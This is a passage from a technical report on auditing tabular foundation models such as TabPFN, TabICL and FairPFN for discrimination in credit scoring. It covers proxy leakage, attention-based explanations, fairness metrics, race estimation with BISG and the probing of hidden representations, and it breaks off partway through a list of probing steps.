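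Attempts to remove group information from the columns can add more of it. A correlation remover, a standard tool, subtracts from each column its linear relationship with the protected attribute. Suppose a table has equal numbers of women and men, and the women work 6.4 fewer hours a week on average. The tool adds 3.2 hours to every woman's entry and subtracts 3.2 from every man's. The averages now match, but if all the original entries were whole numbers, every woman's entry now ends in .2 and every man's in .8. After this kind of treatment, Kenfack and colleagues found that TabPFN v2 could recover the protected attribute with 100 percent accuracy on all eight of their datasets. When they treated the context rows but not the query rows, accuracy on the income task fell to 53.8 percent.

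### Outcomes that record past treatment

The outcomes in a table may reflect discrimination even if the table has no protected column or obvious proxy. The risk is clearest when the outcome is a human decision, such as whether a loan officer approved an application. Defaults can also reflect discrimination, though they look more objective, because a lender that charged women higher interest may have caused some of their defaults. The lender also has no repayment records for applicants it rejected.

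Group information in the outcomes affects an applicant's score only if the model can link the applicant to the affected rows, so this route also depends on the columns. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3 adds a code for the outcome to the cells of each context row before the first layer, uses a second code in the long final stage where the rows interact, and uses the outcomes themselves to compute the final probabilities.

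Balancing the numbers of men and women in the context does not change the outcomes recorded for them. Kenfack and colleagues tried this with TabPFN v2 and saw only marginal improvements. They attribute the limited gains to other problems, such as historical bias.

### Models that process text

SAP's ConTextTab uses column names. It passes every name and text entry through a small pretrained language model and adds the resulting vectors, so the token for a cell combines "sex" with "female". Renaming the "sex" column to "owns a bicycle" could therefore change the prediction. Spinaci and colleagues pretrained the rest of the network on 2.18 million real tables.

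*TILE* (Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) turns each row into text of the form "The occupation is nurse" and runs it through a large language model, by default Llama-3.1-8B. It then takes the vectors for the text columns from a middle layer, compresses them, and passes them to a tabular foundation model along with the original numbers. Because the language model processes the row as a whole, the vector for a job title can depend on a first name in the same row. A numeric column such as age affects the prediction both directly and through the text vectors, so an auditor who changed only the number passed to the tabular model would miss part of its effect.

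Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026), in *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, criticize ordinary tabular models for working in "a semantic vacuum". But this lack of semantic information gives lenders some protection against stereotypes. Commercial products are also giving up that protection. For example, TabPFN-3-Plus accepts free text, and Prior Labs lists insurance claim descriptions among its uses.

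There is little evidence on whether these associations change decisions. The benchmarks for ConTextTab and TILE measure accuracy, so the closest evidence comes from general language models that make the prediction themselves. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 predict from census data who earned more than $50,000, without any labelled examples. Among people who did earn that much, the share it correctly identified was 48 percentage points lower for women than for men. Deleting the sex column but keeping marital status, relationship and occupation reduced the gap to 27 points. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but the gap cannot have come from context rows, because the model was given none.

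In a newer test, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) presented real mortgage applications to four small language models. Each model saw each application twice, with changes only to the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, which was kept within a narrow range. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from heavily Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0 percent of the same applications when the area was changed to a mostly white one. Mistral-7B's denial rate was almost the same in both cases.

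Llama-3.1-8B is also TILE's default language model, although Agarwal and colleagues used a version tuned to follow instructions. TILE uses only the language model's intermediate vectors, and the tabular model learns from the context rows how those vectors relate to the outcome. The mortgage result therefore shows that a component of TILE contains such associations, but not that they affect TILE's predictions.

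Outside knowledge would probably matter most when the context is small. Lefebvre and colleagues report that TILE's lead over the best alternative on numeric targets shrank from 14.3 points with 1,024 context rows to 7.0 with 50,000, although few datasets were large enough for the second comparison. They suggest that models with more data depend less on outside knowledge. Baesens and colleagues found tabular foundation models most useful for lenders with little data, who would have small contexts.

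### How context outcomes become a score

Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that reproduces each model's predictions from its internal state. For TabPFN v2 the best rule is a weighted vote over the context rows:

$$\hat p(\text{default})=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention from the query row to that borrower's row at layer 9, averaged over the layer's six attention heads. Across 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at that layer equal for all context rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the level of always predicting the most common class.

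TabICLv2 follows a different rule. It behaves as if it averaged the final representations of the context rows for each outcome and assigned the query row to the nearest average. Each rule works badly on the other model:

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Attention vote | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

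Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its predicted classes agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect;
- it survives an intervention that keeps only the components named in the rule.

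They report that TabPFN v2 met the joint standard on 40 of the 49 datasets and TabICLv2 on 43. On average, though, the vote is 5 points less accurate than TabPFN v2, and that gap exceeds their own limit. They say Mitra falls short of the standard because of a 4.5-point gap, so it is hard to see why TabPFN v2 should be judged to meet it. The equal-attention test is also weaker than the fourth criterion, because it shows that the model needs this attention pattern, but later layers may still change the result.

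The simple rules work less well with many classes or numeric targets. The vote's mean correlation with TabPFN v2 drops from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. For numeric targets, such as the size of a loss, no simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's predictions. Loan default has only two classes, and the vote's correlation was 0.971 on a widely used German credit dataset.

TabPFN-3 is designed to classify by a weighted vote of the context rows. Prior Labs replaced the usual classification output layer with one that averages the context outcomes, using attention weights computed from the last layer's representations. Apart from averaging over several passes and any later calibration, the model's predicted probability of default is the weighted share of past borrowers in the context who defaulted.

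### A vote between two postcodes

Consider Northside and Southside again, with group members making up 80 percent of customers in Northside and 20 percent in Southside. As an invented illustration, suppose that 30 percent of Northside's past customers defaulted and 10 percent of Southside's. The table has no column for race or any other protected attribute. Applicant G gives 70 percent of the attention to Northside rows and 30 percent to Southside rows, while for applicant H the shares are reversed. If attention within each postcode is unrelated to who defaulted, the vote gives

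$$\text{G: }0.7\times0.30+0.3\times0.10=0.24,\qquad \text{H: }0.3\times0.30+0.7\times0.10=0.16.$$

The 8-point gap is the difference in attention (0.4) times the difference in default rates (0.2). The calculation doesn't use race directly, but G's higher score comes from a neighbourhood where most customers are group members.

The same sum shows how biased outcomes affect predictions. Suppose the outcomes were loan officers' decisions, and the officers had wrongly refused an extra 10 percent of Northside's applicants. If attention stayed the same, this would add 7 points to G's predicted chance of refusal and 3 points to H's.

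In TabPFN v2, attention at layer 9 concentrates on a handful of rows, so a score can depend on a few past borrowers. Most of this attention goes to rows with the same outcome class as the query row. The earlier layers have evidently done much of the sorting already, and they may have used proxies. The attention weights show which past borrowers' outcomes make up the score, but not why the network matched the applicant to them.

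### What an auditor could measure

An auditor who knows the group of each context row can add up the attention that goes to members:

$$A=\sum_i \alpha_i\,m_i,\qquad m_i=1\text{ for members and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

The share of attention that goes to members' rows is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for G and 0.38 for H, while members make up 0.50 of the context. If G is a member, that 62 percent goes to rows from G's own group.

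The auditor can also estimate how much the imbalance changes the score. If members and non-members of the same postcode default at the same rate, the attention-weighted default rate for G is 28.1 percent among the member rows and 17.4 percent among the other rows. Giving each group half of the attention would then lower G's score from 24.0 to 22.7 percent.

Neither number proves that group itself matters. Without a group column, two context rows with the same entries and outcome receive practically the same attention, whatever group the borrowers belong to. Any imbalance must come from the recorded columns, and it would be just as large if a factory closure explained Northside's defaults. Repeating the measurement within Northside is more informative. If more than 80 percent of G's attention to Northside rows goes to group members, columns other than postcode are also acting as proxies.

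A balanced result would not rule out reliance on proxies either. If the early layers used proxies to place G among likely defaulters, the attention at layer 9 could still go equally to defaulters from both groups.

The measurement requires access to the network. In TabPFN v2, distance between the original table entries explained only about 22 percent of the variation in attention, while distance between representations one layer earlier explained 48 percent. An auditor who looked up G's nearest neighbours in the table would often miss the borrowers the model attends to most.

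Nobody seems to have published this test for race or sex. Biloš and colleagues broke attention down by outcome, and the same breakdown by group would be simple to add. TabPFN v2's weights are open, and the German credit data record age and sex.

TabICLv2 allows a different calculation. Let $h$ be the query row's final representation, and $\mu_d$ and $\mu_r$ the averages for context rows that defaulted and repaid. The row is closer to the defaulters when

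$$\lVert h-\mu_r\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_d\rVert^2=2h\cdot(\mu_d-\mu_r)+\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_d\rVert^2$$

is positive. Only the first term on the right depends on the applicant. The average gap between two groups is therefore twice the difference between their mean representations, multiplied by $\mu_d-\mu_r$. But this is little more than the gap in scores written in internal terms, so an output audit would already have found it.

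### When the context rows change

An audit of a tabular foundation model applies to one combination of weights and context rows. Suppose the factory reopens and Northside's default rate falls to 20 percent in the next batch of loans. With attention unchanged, G's score becomes 17 percent and H's 13 percent, so the gap halves even though the lender has not changed the model.

The choice of context rows matters, as well as their age. On a census dataset about income, Kenfack and colleagues ran TabPFN v2 with the same weights on ordinary context rows and on rows selected because their protected attribute was hard to predict. With the selected rows, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions fell from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.1 percent. Context size had less effect on unfairness, which rose slightly as rows were added and levelled off above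 about 700 rows.

Some context rows also influence predictions more than others. Biloš and colleagues flipped the outcomes of the 15 percent of context rows closest to all the rest, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points for TabPFN v2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. Errors or prejudice in the records of typical borrowers could therefore affect predictions for many applicants.

Several models vary their context rows automatically. By default, ConTextTab draws eight random samples of context rows and averages the predictions, so an auditor needs the random seed to reproduce a score. TabDPT is designed to retrieve context rows that resemble the query row, so changing an applicant's postcode in an output audit may also change the context. The auditor then has to decide whether to hold the context fixed. Biloš and colleagues also found that, with a single pass, reordering the columns changed accuracy by up to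 8 points.

A vendor's audit on public datasets therefore reveals little about a bank's loans, and the bank's own audit goes out of date when the bank refreshes the context. Distilled models of the kind Creditplus plans to use have no context rows, so an audit of one remains valid for the same kind of applicants until the bank distils a new model.

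## Auditing a model from its inputs and outputs

An output audit treats the network and its context rows as one fixed function that turns an applicant's row into a score. The auditor submits rows and studies the scores. Some audits compare decisions across groups, while others change part of a row and measure how the score changes. Different audits need different data, such as each applicant's group or the outcomes of past loans, and lenders often lack one or the other.

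### Gaps in decisions and errors

Suppose 100 people from Northside and 100 from Southside apply for loans. Group members again make up 80 percent of Northside's applicants and 20 percent of Southside's. As in the earlier illustration, 30 percent of Northside's applicants and 10 percent of Southside's would default. The lender approves 50 percent of Northside's applicants and 80 percent of Southside's.

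| Applicants | Number | Approved | Would repay | Approved and would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, members | 80 | 40 | 56 | 32 |
| Northside, non-members | 20 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Southside, members | 20 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Southside, non-members | 80 | 64 | 72 | 60 |

The lender approves 56 of the 100 members and 74 of the 100 non-members. The demographic parity difference is the gap between these rates. With $\hat Y=1$ for approval, $m$ for members and $n$ for non-members, it is

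$$\Delta_{DP}=\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid m)-P(\hat Y=1\mid n)\right|=|0.56-0.74|=0.18.$$

The adverse impact ratio divides the two rates instead of subtracting them, which gives 0.56/0.74, or 0.76. Under guidelines that US employment agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, and auditors of credit models often use the same threshold.

Both measures can be calculated from just the decisions and each applicant's group. They don't account for whether applicants would repay, so a low ratio may reflect real differences in risk. Both also depend on the lender's cutoff. Most academic studies count a prediction as positive when its probability exceeds 50 percent, so the gaps they report are a poor guide to the gaps at a lender that refuses everyone with a risk above 10 percent.

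In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) calculated the ratio for models fitted to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. No model received a protected attribute. The ratio for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup was 0.67 with logistic regression and 0.58 with a more accurate neural network. Neither model is a tabular foundation model, but the result gives lenders a reason to repeat the audit when they switch to a more accurate model.

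Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. With $Y=1$ for applicants who would repay and $Y=0$ for those who would default, the gaps are

$$\delta_y=\left|P(\hat Y=1\mid m,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=1\mid n,Y=y)\right|,\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Among people who would repay, the lender approves 47 of 74 members (63.5 percent) and 68 of 86 non-members (79.1 percent). This 15.6-point gap, $\delta_1$, is the equal opportunity difference. Among people who would default, it approves 9 of 26 members and 6 of 14 non-members, an 8.2-point gap. The equalized odds difference is usually defined as the larger of the two gaps, though some authors add them, which gives 23.8 points here.

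A lender can rarely calculate these numbers for its own applicants, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Public benchmark datasets don't have this problem because they include an outcome for everyone.

### Comparing people of similar risk

The lender in the table treats neighbours alike: it approves half of each group in Northside and 80 percent of each group in Southside. An auditor who compares people within strata, and weights each stratum $s$ by its share $w_s$ of applicants, therefore finds no gap:

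$$\Delta_{\text{strata}}=\sum_s w_s\left[P(\hat Y=1\mid m,s)-P(\hat Y=1\mid n,s)\right]=0.$$

This is the right answer if postcode is a legitimate measure of risk, but if postcode is a proxy for group, the auditor has adjusted away the effect the audit was meant to find. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that regressions that adjust for all of a model's inputs have the same weakness. If the auditor adjusts for too few inputs, part of the remaining gap may reflect ordinary differences in credit risk.

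A calibration check stratifies by the model's own score and compares what happened afterward. A score is calibrated for both groups if

$$P(\text{default}\mid \text{score}=s,m)=P(\text{default}\mid \text{score}=s,n)=s.$$

Like the comparison of default rates within each postcode described earlier, this check can tell a group effect from a factory closure.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that calibration and equalized odds generally conflict when groups default at different rates. In the table, scores of 30 percent for Northside and 10 percent for Southside are calibrated for both groups, yet the equalized odds difference is 15.6 points. An auditor therefore has to decide which criterion matters before treating a gap as a fault.

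Coots and colleagues combined a calibration check with a test of profits, using 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent.

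The team did not have the lender's risk score, so it trained a boosted-tree model on the same features. Leaving out race and sex made the model underestimate default among Black borrowers, which favoured them, and slightly overestimate it among women, which cost them money. Adding both attributes corrected the calibration but raised AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A model can therefore be systematically wrong about a group without any noticeable loss of accuracy.

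Comparing raw default rates would have been a weaker test, because the rates can differ even when a lender holds both groups to the same standard. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a risk below 10 percent, with most approved members near 8 percent and most approved non-members near 2 percent. The profit test largely avoids this problem but covers only people who received loans, so it would not detect a lender that refused qualified members at random.

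### Changing the protected attribute

If the table has a column for the protected attribute, the auditor can change that entry and leave the rest of the row alone. For a person with other features $x$, the effect is

$$\Delta(x)=f(x,m)-f(x,n).$$

The test doesn't require outcome data and gives a result for each person. If a lender uses the full Northside formula, in which group adds 0.06 to the risk, the result is always 6 percentage points. If the lender deletes the group column, the result is necessarily zero, even though postcode now carries part of the group's effect. The altered row may also describe an unlikely person, such as a man whose "relationship" entry is still "wife", and a model's prediction for such a row may be unreliable.

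Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, used the same idea to make predictions, keeping the protected attribute in the table and averaging each person's prediction over both of its values. This removed more of the attribute's causal effect than deleting the column did, probably because of the omitted-variable bias described earlier, since the model relies less on proxies when the column is present. Averaging worked best where the attribute affected the outcome directly. Where it also affected other features, those features still carried its influence into the prediction.

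A fuller test would change both the protected attribute and the features it affects, using a causal model of the kind Kusner and colleagues require. Robertson and colleagues included a version that averages the predictions for the actual person and for a counterfactual person with the other attribute value and all its consequences. This version did well on their synthetic data, where they knew the true causal model, but a lender would have to estimate that model.

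### Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution divides a score among the columns. It starts from the average score, reveals a person's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected score. Because the order matters, it averages over all orders. For feature $j$ in the set of features $F$,

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right],$$

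where $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average.

The result depends on how the auditor fills in the unknown features. Suppose the lender that deleted the group column scores a group member in Northside with average debt. The 3.6-point effect of postcode puts this person 1.8 points above the average. If the auditor draws unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones, postcode gets all 1.8 points and group gets none.

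The auditor can instead draw unknown features from people who match the known ones. Learning that the person is a member raises the chance of a Northside address from 50 to 80 percent, which raises the expected score by 0.3 × 3.6 = 1.08 points. Learning of membership after the postcode adds nothing. Group therefore gets the average of the two contributions, 0.54 points, and postcode gets the remaining 1.26.

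Neither way of drawing values establishes reliance. Drawing from the whole population shows which columns the formula uses but not which of them are proxies. Drawing from matching people gives group some credit for any used column that correlates with it, including a postcode that matters only because of the factory.

Computation is another limit. Ten columns have 1,024 possible subsets, so auditors of wide tables usually test only a sample. With a tabular foundation model, they can also delete columns from both the context and query rows and run the model again. But the model may then use the remaining columns as proxies for the deleted ones, so this method measures how much a column adds to the others rather than how the model used it in the original run.

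### Audits of indirect influence

Adler and colleagues designed a test for attributes that influence a model only through other columns, in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016). They leave the model alone and change the test rows as little as possible, until the other columns no longer reveal the attribute. Suppose the 70th percentile of weekly hours is 38 for women and 42 for men. The method gives people at that percentile in either group 40 hours, and treats every other percentile the same way. For a category such as postcode, it reassigns some people so that both groups have the same mix. The influence of the attribute is the loss of accuracy:

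$$\text{influence}=\text{accuracy}(X)-\text{accuracy}(\tilde X),$$

where $X$ holds the original rows and $\tilde X$ the altered ones.

A fall in accuracy suggests that the model used information connected with sex. However, the method alters columns one at a time, so combinations of columns may still reveal sex. The measure can also miss influence, because accuracy may stay the same if the changes correct some predictions and spoil others. With a tabular foundation model, the auditor should alter only the query rows, because altering the context as well would let the model learn a new relationship from the altered columns.

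*Disentangling Influence* (2019), by Marx and colleagues, goes further by producing a number for each person. It trains an encoder that splits a row into the protected attribute and a remainder $z$ that carries no information about it, and a decoder $r$ that rebuilds the row from the two. The auditor keeps $z$, switches the attribute, rebuilds the row and runs the original model:

$$\text{influence}(z)=f(r(z,m))-f(r(z,n)).$$

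The decoder changes the proxies along with the attribute, so the test works even when the model has no group column. An auditor can also calculate Shapley attributions for $z$ and the attribute rather than for the original columns.

With a perfect encoder and decoder, the average influence is something a much simpler audit already provides. Because $z$ has the same distribution in both groups, averaging over it gives

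$$E_z\left[f(r(z,m))-f(r(z,n))\right]=E[f(X)\mid m]-E[f(X)\mid n],$$

which is the difference between the groups' mean scores. In the Northside example, switching group changes the postcode of 60 percent of people on balance, so the average is 0.6 × 3.6, or about 2.2 points. What the method adds is detail, such as which people the proxies affect and whether effects in opposite directions cancel out.

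The individual numbers will be wrong if the encoder leaves group information in $z$ or the decoder rebuilds rows badly. Even perfect encoders can disagree about individuals, because many ways of splitting a row leave $z$ independent of group. The split is also statistical, so the factory version of Northside again gives the same result.

### When the auditor has to guess race

Most of these tests need to know who belongs to which group. US lenders other than mortgage lenders generally may not collect that information, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, a paper by the US consumer finance regulator on how it estimates race instead. Its method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood. For group $r$, surname $s$ and area $g$,

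$$P(r\mid s,g)\propto P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r),$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum over all groups turns it into a probability.

Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain surname are members, and an applicant with that name lives in Northside. In the example, 80 percent of members and 20 percent of non-members live there. The estimated probability that the applicant is a member is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63 percent.

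The formula assumes that surname and area are independent within each group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* notes that relatives who share a name and live near each other violate this assumption. Census data add other errors because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassified 15.1 percent of Florida voters and often labels minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

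BISG is mostly limited to the United States because few other countries publish surname counts by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces those counts with lists of names typical of each group, which could allow similar audits elsewhere.

How the auditor uses the estimates matters as much as their accuracy. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared two approaches. One assigns each person to a group if the estimated probability passes a threshold. The other counts everyone in both groups, weighted by probability:

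$$\hat\mu(u)=\frac{\sum_i P(u\mid Z_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i P(u\mid Z_i)}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is what the auditor knows about person $i$, and $\hat\mu(u)$ is the estimated approval rate of group $u$.

Suppose the auditor of the 200 applicants knows only their postcodes. A threshold of one half labels everyone in Northside a member and everyone in Southside a non-member, so the measured gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points, although the true gap is 18. Weighting each applicant by the probability of membership given their postcode yields approval rates of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent for members and 74 percent for non-members, which match the true rates.

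Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that it approves members 10 points less often than non-members in the same postcode, with rates of 48 and 58 percent in Northside and 72 and 82 percent in Southside. The overall rate in each postcode is unchanged, so the weighted estimate is still 18 points, but the true gap is now 24.4. Chen and colleagues show that the error in each group's rate is

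$$\hat\mu(u)-\mu(u)\rightarrow-\frac{E\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf 1\{A=u\},\hat Y\mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)},$$

where $A$ is the true group. The covariance measures how far decisions still follow group among people whom the auditor cannot tell apart.

This is a serious weakness in an audit for proxies, because a tabular foundation model may pick up group differences from weekly hours, employer or spending, none of which enter the auditor's estimate. The weighted gap includes the effect of name and address but misses any effect the other proxies add, and it can miss more as the model's proxies become more sophisticated.

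Based on the postcode totals alone, the gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 70 points against members to 10 points in their favour. At one extreme, the lender approved 30 percent of members and all non-members. At the other, it approved 70 percent of members and 60 percent of non-members. Surnames narrow such ranges but do not usually reduce them to a single number.

Regressions that use guessed race as a category have a similar problem. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* shows that each coefficient mixes several groups' true effects, because each guessed group contains people from the others. If 80 percent of the labels in each guessed group are right and errors are unrelated to decisions, an 18-point gap shrinks to 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points. In practice, the errors follow neighbourhood and income, which also affect decisions, so the measured gap can be too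 large or too small. *STRATA* reports that such errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43 percent.

Statisticians have developed corrections, including one called BIRDiE, which McCartan and Fisher describe. It uses surname as a source of information about race. On North Carolina voter records, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. Its key assumption is that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, address and the other recorded variables are known. A model that accepts free text could break this assumption, because a name in the text could affect the score directly.

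### What audits of tabular foundation models found

Published audits of tabular foundation models use datasets that record the protected attribute, so the auditors did not have to infer it. Kenfack and colleagues measured how well TabPFN v2 can predict protected attributes from other columns. In the same study, they ran TabPFN v2, TabICL and TabDPT on eight datasets. Five are census tasks for Alabama, with sex as the protected attribute. The other three concern diabetes, German credit and attributes of celebrity photographs.

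Without any fairness intervention, no model was consistently fairer than the others. TabPFN v2's demographic parity difference was 14.2 percentage points when predicting incomes above $50,000 but only 1.8 points when predicting public health coverage, even though the other columns predicted a person's sex more reliably in the coverage task. So a strong proxy did not by itself produce a large gap in predictions.

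The measured disparity also depended on the metric. When predicting employment, TabPFN v2 had a parity difference of only 1.1 points but an equalized odds difference of 8.2 points, so an auditor who checked only parity would have missed the difference in error rates between groups.

Kenfack and colleagues then tried three ways to make the predictions fairer. Balancing the group sizes in the context changed little. Selecting context rows whose protected attribute is hard to predict had a larger effect. To select these rows, they trained a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a person belongs to one of the two groups, and used separate rows to find a limit $\tau$ that its errors rarely exceed. They kept a context row only if $1-\tau\le\hat p\le\tau$, meaning neither group could be ruled out.

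With TabPFN as the classifier, this lowered the parity difference on the income task from 14.2 to 8.9 points and reduced accuracy only from 80.8 to 80.1 percent. On health coverage, however, the equal opportunity difference rose from 5.1 to 7.8 points and accuracy fell from 84.7 to 81.6 percent. The abstract calls the improvement consistent, but that is too strong when a single setting is used for all eight datasets. The paper reports that stricter selection helped on the harder datasets.

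The third method, the correlation remover, raised the parity difference on the income task from 14.2 to 26.8 points and the equal opportunity difference from 5.5 to 27.4. The tool shifts every woman's entries by one set of constants and every man's by another, which lets the model recover sex perfectly.

The tool in effect restored the deleted sex column in another form. In the Northside example too, the groups' average scores differ more when the lender has the group column than when it has only postcode. Accuracy on the income task rose from 80.8 to 81.4 percent, as one would expect if the model had gained information.

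The tool had little effect on some other datasets and modestly reduced the gap for the photographs. Kenfack and colleagues recommend applying it only to the context rows, which improved fairness on the income task. An auditor can detect the failure without inspecting the model's internals by having the model predict sex from the treated columns.

Small datasets limit what such audits can establish. On German credit, which has about 1,000 rows, TabPFN v2's parity difference was 5.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5 across runs. Most differences between methods on that dataset could be noise.

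Newer models do not look clearly less fair than older methods. In their work on FairTFM, Kenfack and colleagues tested several models on 120 census tasks covering sex, race and age in eight US states. The average parity difference was 12.1 points for TabPFN-2.5, 12.0 for TabICLv2 and 11.6 for boosted trees with default settings. The equalized odds differences were 14.5, 14.0 and 14.4 points, respectively. The paper's charts show the two foundation models in the most unfair region, but the differences between models are much smaller than the variation between tasks. The foundation models were also about 2.6 points more accurate than the trees.

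*Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?* (Schiffman, 2025) also found no significant difference in fairness between TabPFN and three conventional models on three standard datasets. When TabPFN and logistic regression were treated the same way, their equal opportunity differences for income were 2.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. The paper's headline claim, that logistic regression's gap was 3.4 times smaller than TabPFN's, comes from a comparison in which only logistic regression had a separate cutoff for each group.

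*Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) used TabPFN v2 on US health survey data to produce ranges meant to contain a patient's true level of an inflammation marker 90 percent of the time. The ranges met that target in every sex and racial group, but this result doesn't show whether the predictions rely on race.

### Biased samples

A lender's records may leave out some kinds of people. Liu and Khalil simulated this by removing 70 percent of the rows from selected subgroups, such as women with long working hours in a census dataset on income. They compared the results with those from an unbiased sample of the same size.

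Pretraining on causal models evidently did not make up for the people missing from the biased sample. On the census data, that sample lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 86 to 81 percent and raised its parity difference from 16 to 23 points. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, matched TabPFN's accuracy in both cases, but its parity difference rose only from 12 to 16 points. On the law student data, TabPFN's equalized odds difference was 33 points and the random forest's was 23, although the text says TabPFN's was among the lowest.

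TabPFN's accuracy advantage was clearest on two smaller datasets, one of bank customers and one of heart patients. The heart results call for caution because the paper lists 303 patients but describes samples of 500, so some patients may appear more than once.

Liu and Khalil also tested for reliance on spurious correlations by adding an artificial column that tracked the outcome in the context rows and reversing the relationship in the query rows. On the heart data, 87 percent of TabPFN's predictions stayed the same, compared with 51 percent for logistic regression. On the law data, only 27 percent of TabPFN's predictions stayed the same, and its accuracy fell to 21 percent, while the random forest still reached 56 percent. The claim that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations therefore holds for some tables but not for the law data.

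Biased records can mislead the auditor as well as the model. If the test rows come from the same incomplete source, the audit will measure disparities only among the people who remain in the records. Liu and Khalil could see the harm from the missing records because they had the full data.

### FairPFN

Robertson and colleagues built FairPFN to remove a protected attribute's causal effect without asking the user for a causal diagram. Its pretraining resembles TabPFN's, with one change. For every synthetic table, the generating program draws a causal model with a binary protected attribute and produces biased outcomes. It then cuts all the arrows that lead out of the attribute and generates the outcomes again. FairPFN sees the biased rows as context but has to predict the fair outcomes. It therefore approximates

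$$p(y_{\text{fair}}\mid x,D)=\int p(y_{\text{fair}}\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi,$$

where $D$ is the biased context and $\varphi$ ranges over causal models that could have produced it. The user only has to mark which column is the protected attribute.

Tests of FairPFN used synthetic tables and two real datasets, on law school admissions and income. They measured how much the average prediction would change if everyone's protected attribute changed, along with whatever that attribute affects. On the real datasets this effect was below 0.01, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Individual predictions changed by less than 0.05 on the law data and less than 0.2 on the income data. FairPFN was less precise on synthetic tables, mainly those with fewer than 250 rows.

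These numbers depend on assumptions about cause and effect. Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal diagram to calculate the effects for the real datasets. FairPFN assumes that no other variable causes the protected attribute or shares a cause with it. In the Northside example, it would tend to treat any link between group and postcode as an effect of group, even if both had a common cause. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that such questions cannot in general be answered from data alone, so FairPFN's answer has to come from its pretraining. When the synthetic data violated FairPFN's assumption, the model behaved like an ordinary classifier.

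FairPFN also handles only one attribute at a time. On the law data, removing the effect of race made the predictions more correlated with sex than the ordinary model's were. A lender that used FairPFN to address one kind of discrimination would still need to audit for the others.

FairPFN lost more accuracy in the wider test by Kenfack and colleagues. Over the 120 census tasks, it had the smallest average parity difference of the final models, 4.3 points, but its AUC was 0.695, compared with about 0.80 for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2. Part of that gap is expected, because FairPFN predicts what would have happened without the attribute's influence, while the benchmark scores it against actual outcomes.

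An auditor could also use FairPFN as a reference by giving it the lender's context rows and comparing its scores with those of the lender's model. Large differences would identify applicants whose scores deserve a closer look, but they would not prove that the lender's model relies on a protected attribute or its proxies, because the two models also differ in accuracy and in what they were trained to predict.

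## Reading protected attributes from hidden representations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can test whether they reveal a person's group, even when the table has no group column. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as sex from a representation. If a probe can distinguish women from men among borrowers it was not trained on, the activations carry information about sex. Probing cannot establish whether the model uses that information; that requires an intervention.

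### The probing procedure

Suppose a lender has deleted the sex column from its loan table but knows the sex of 10,000 past borrowers from a survey. To probe the model, an auditor can

1. choose 6,000 borrowers as context rows, with their loan outcomes, and keep these rows and the random seed fixed;
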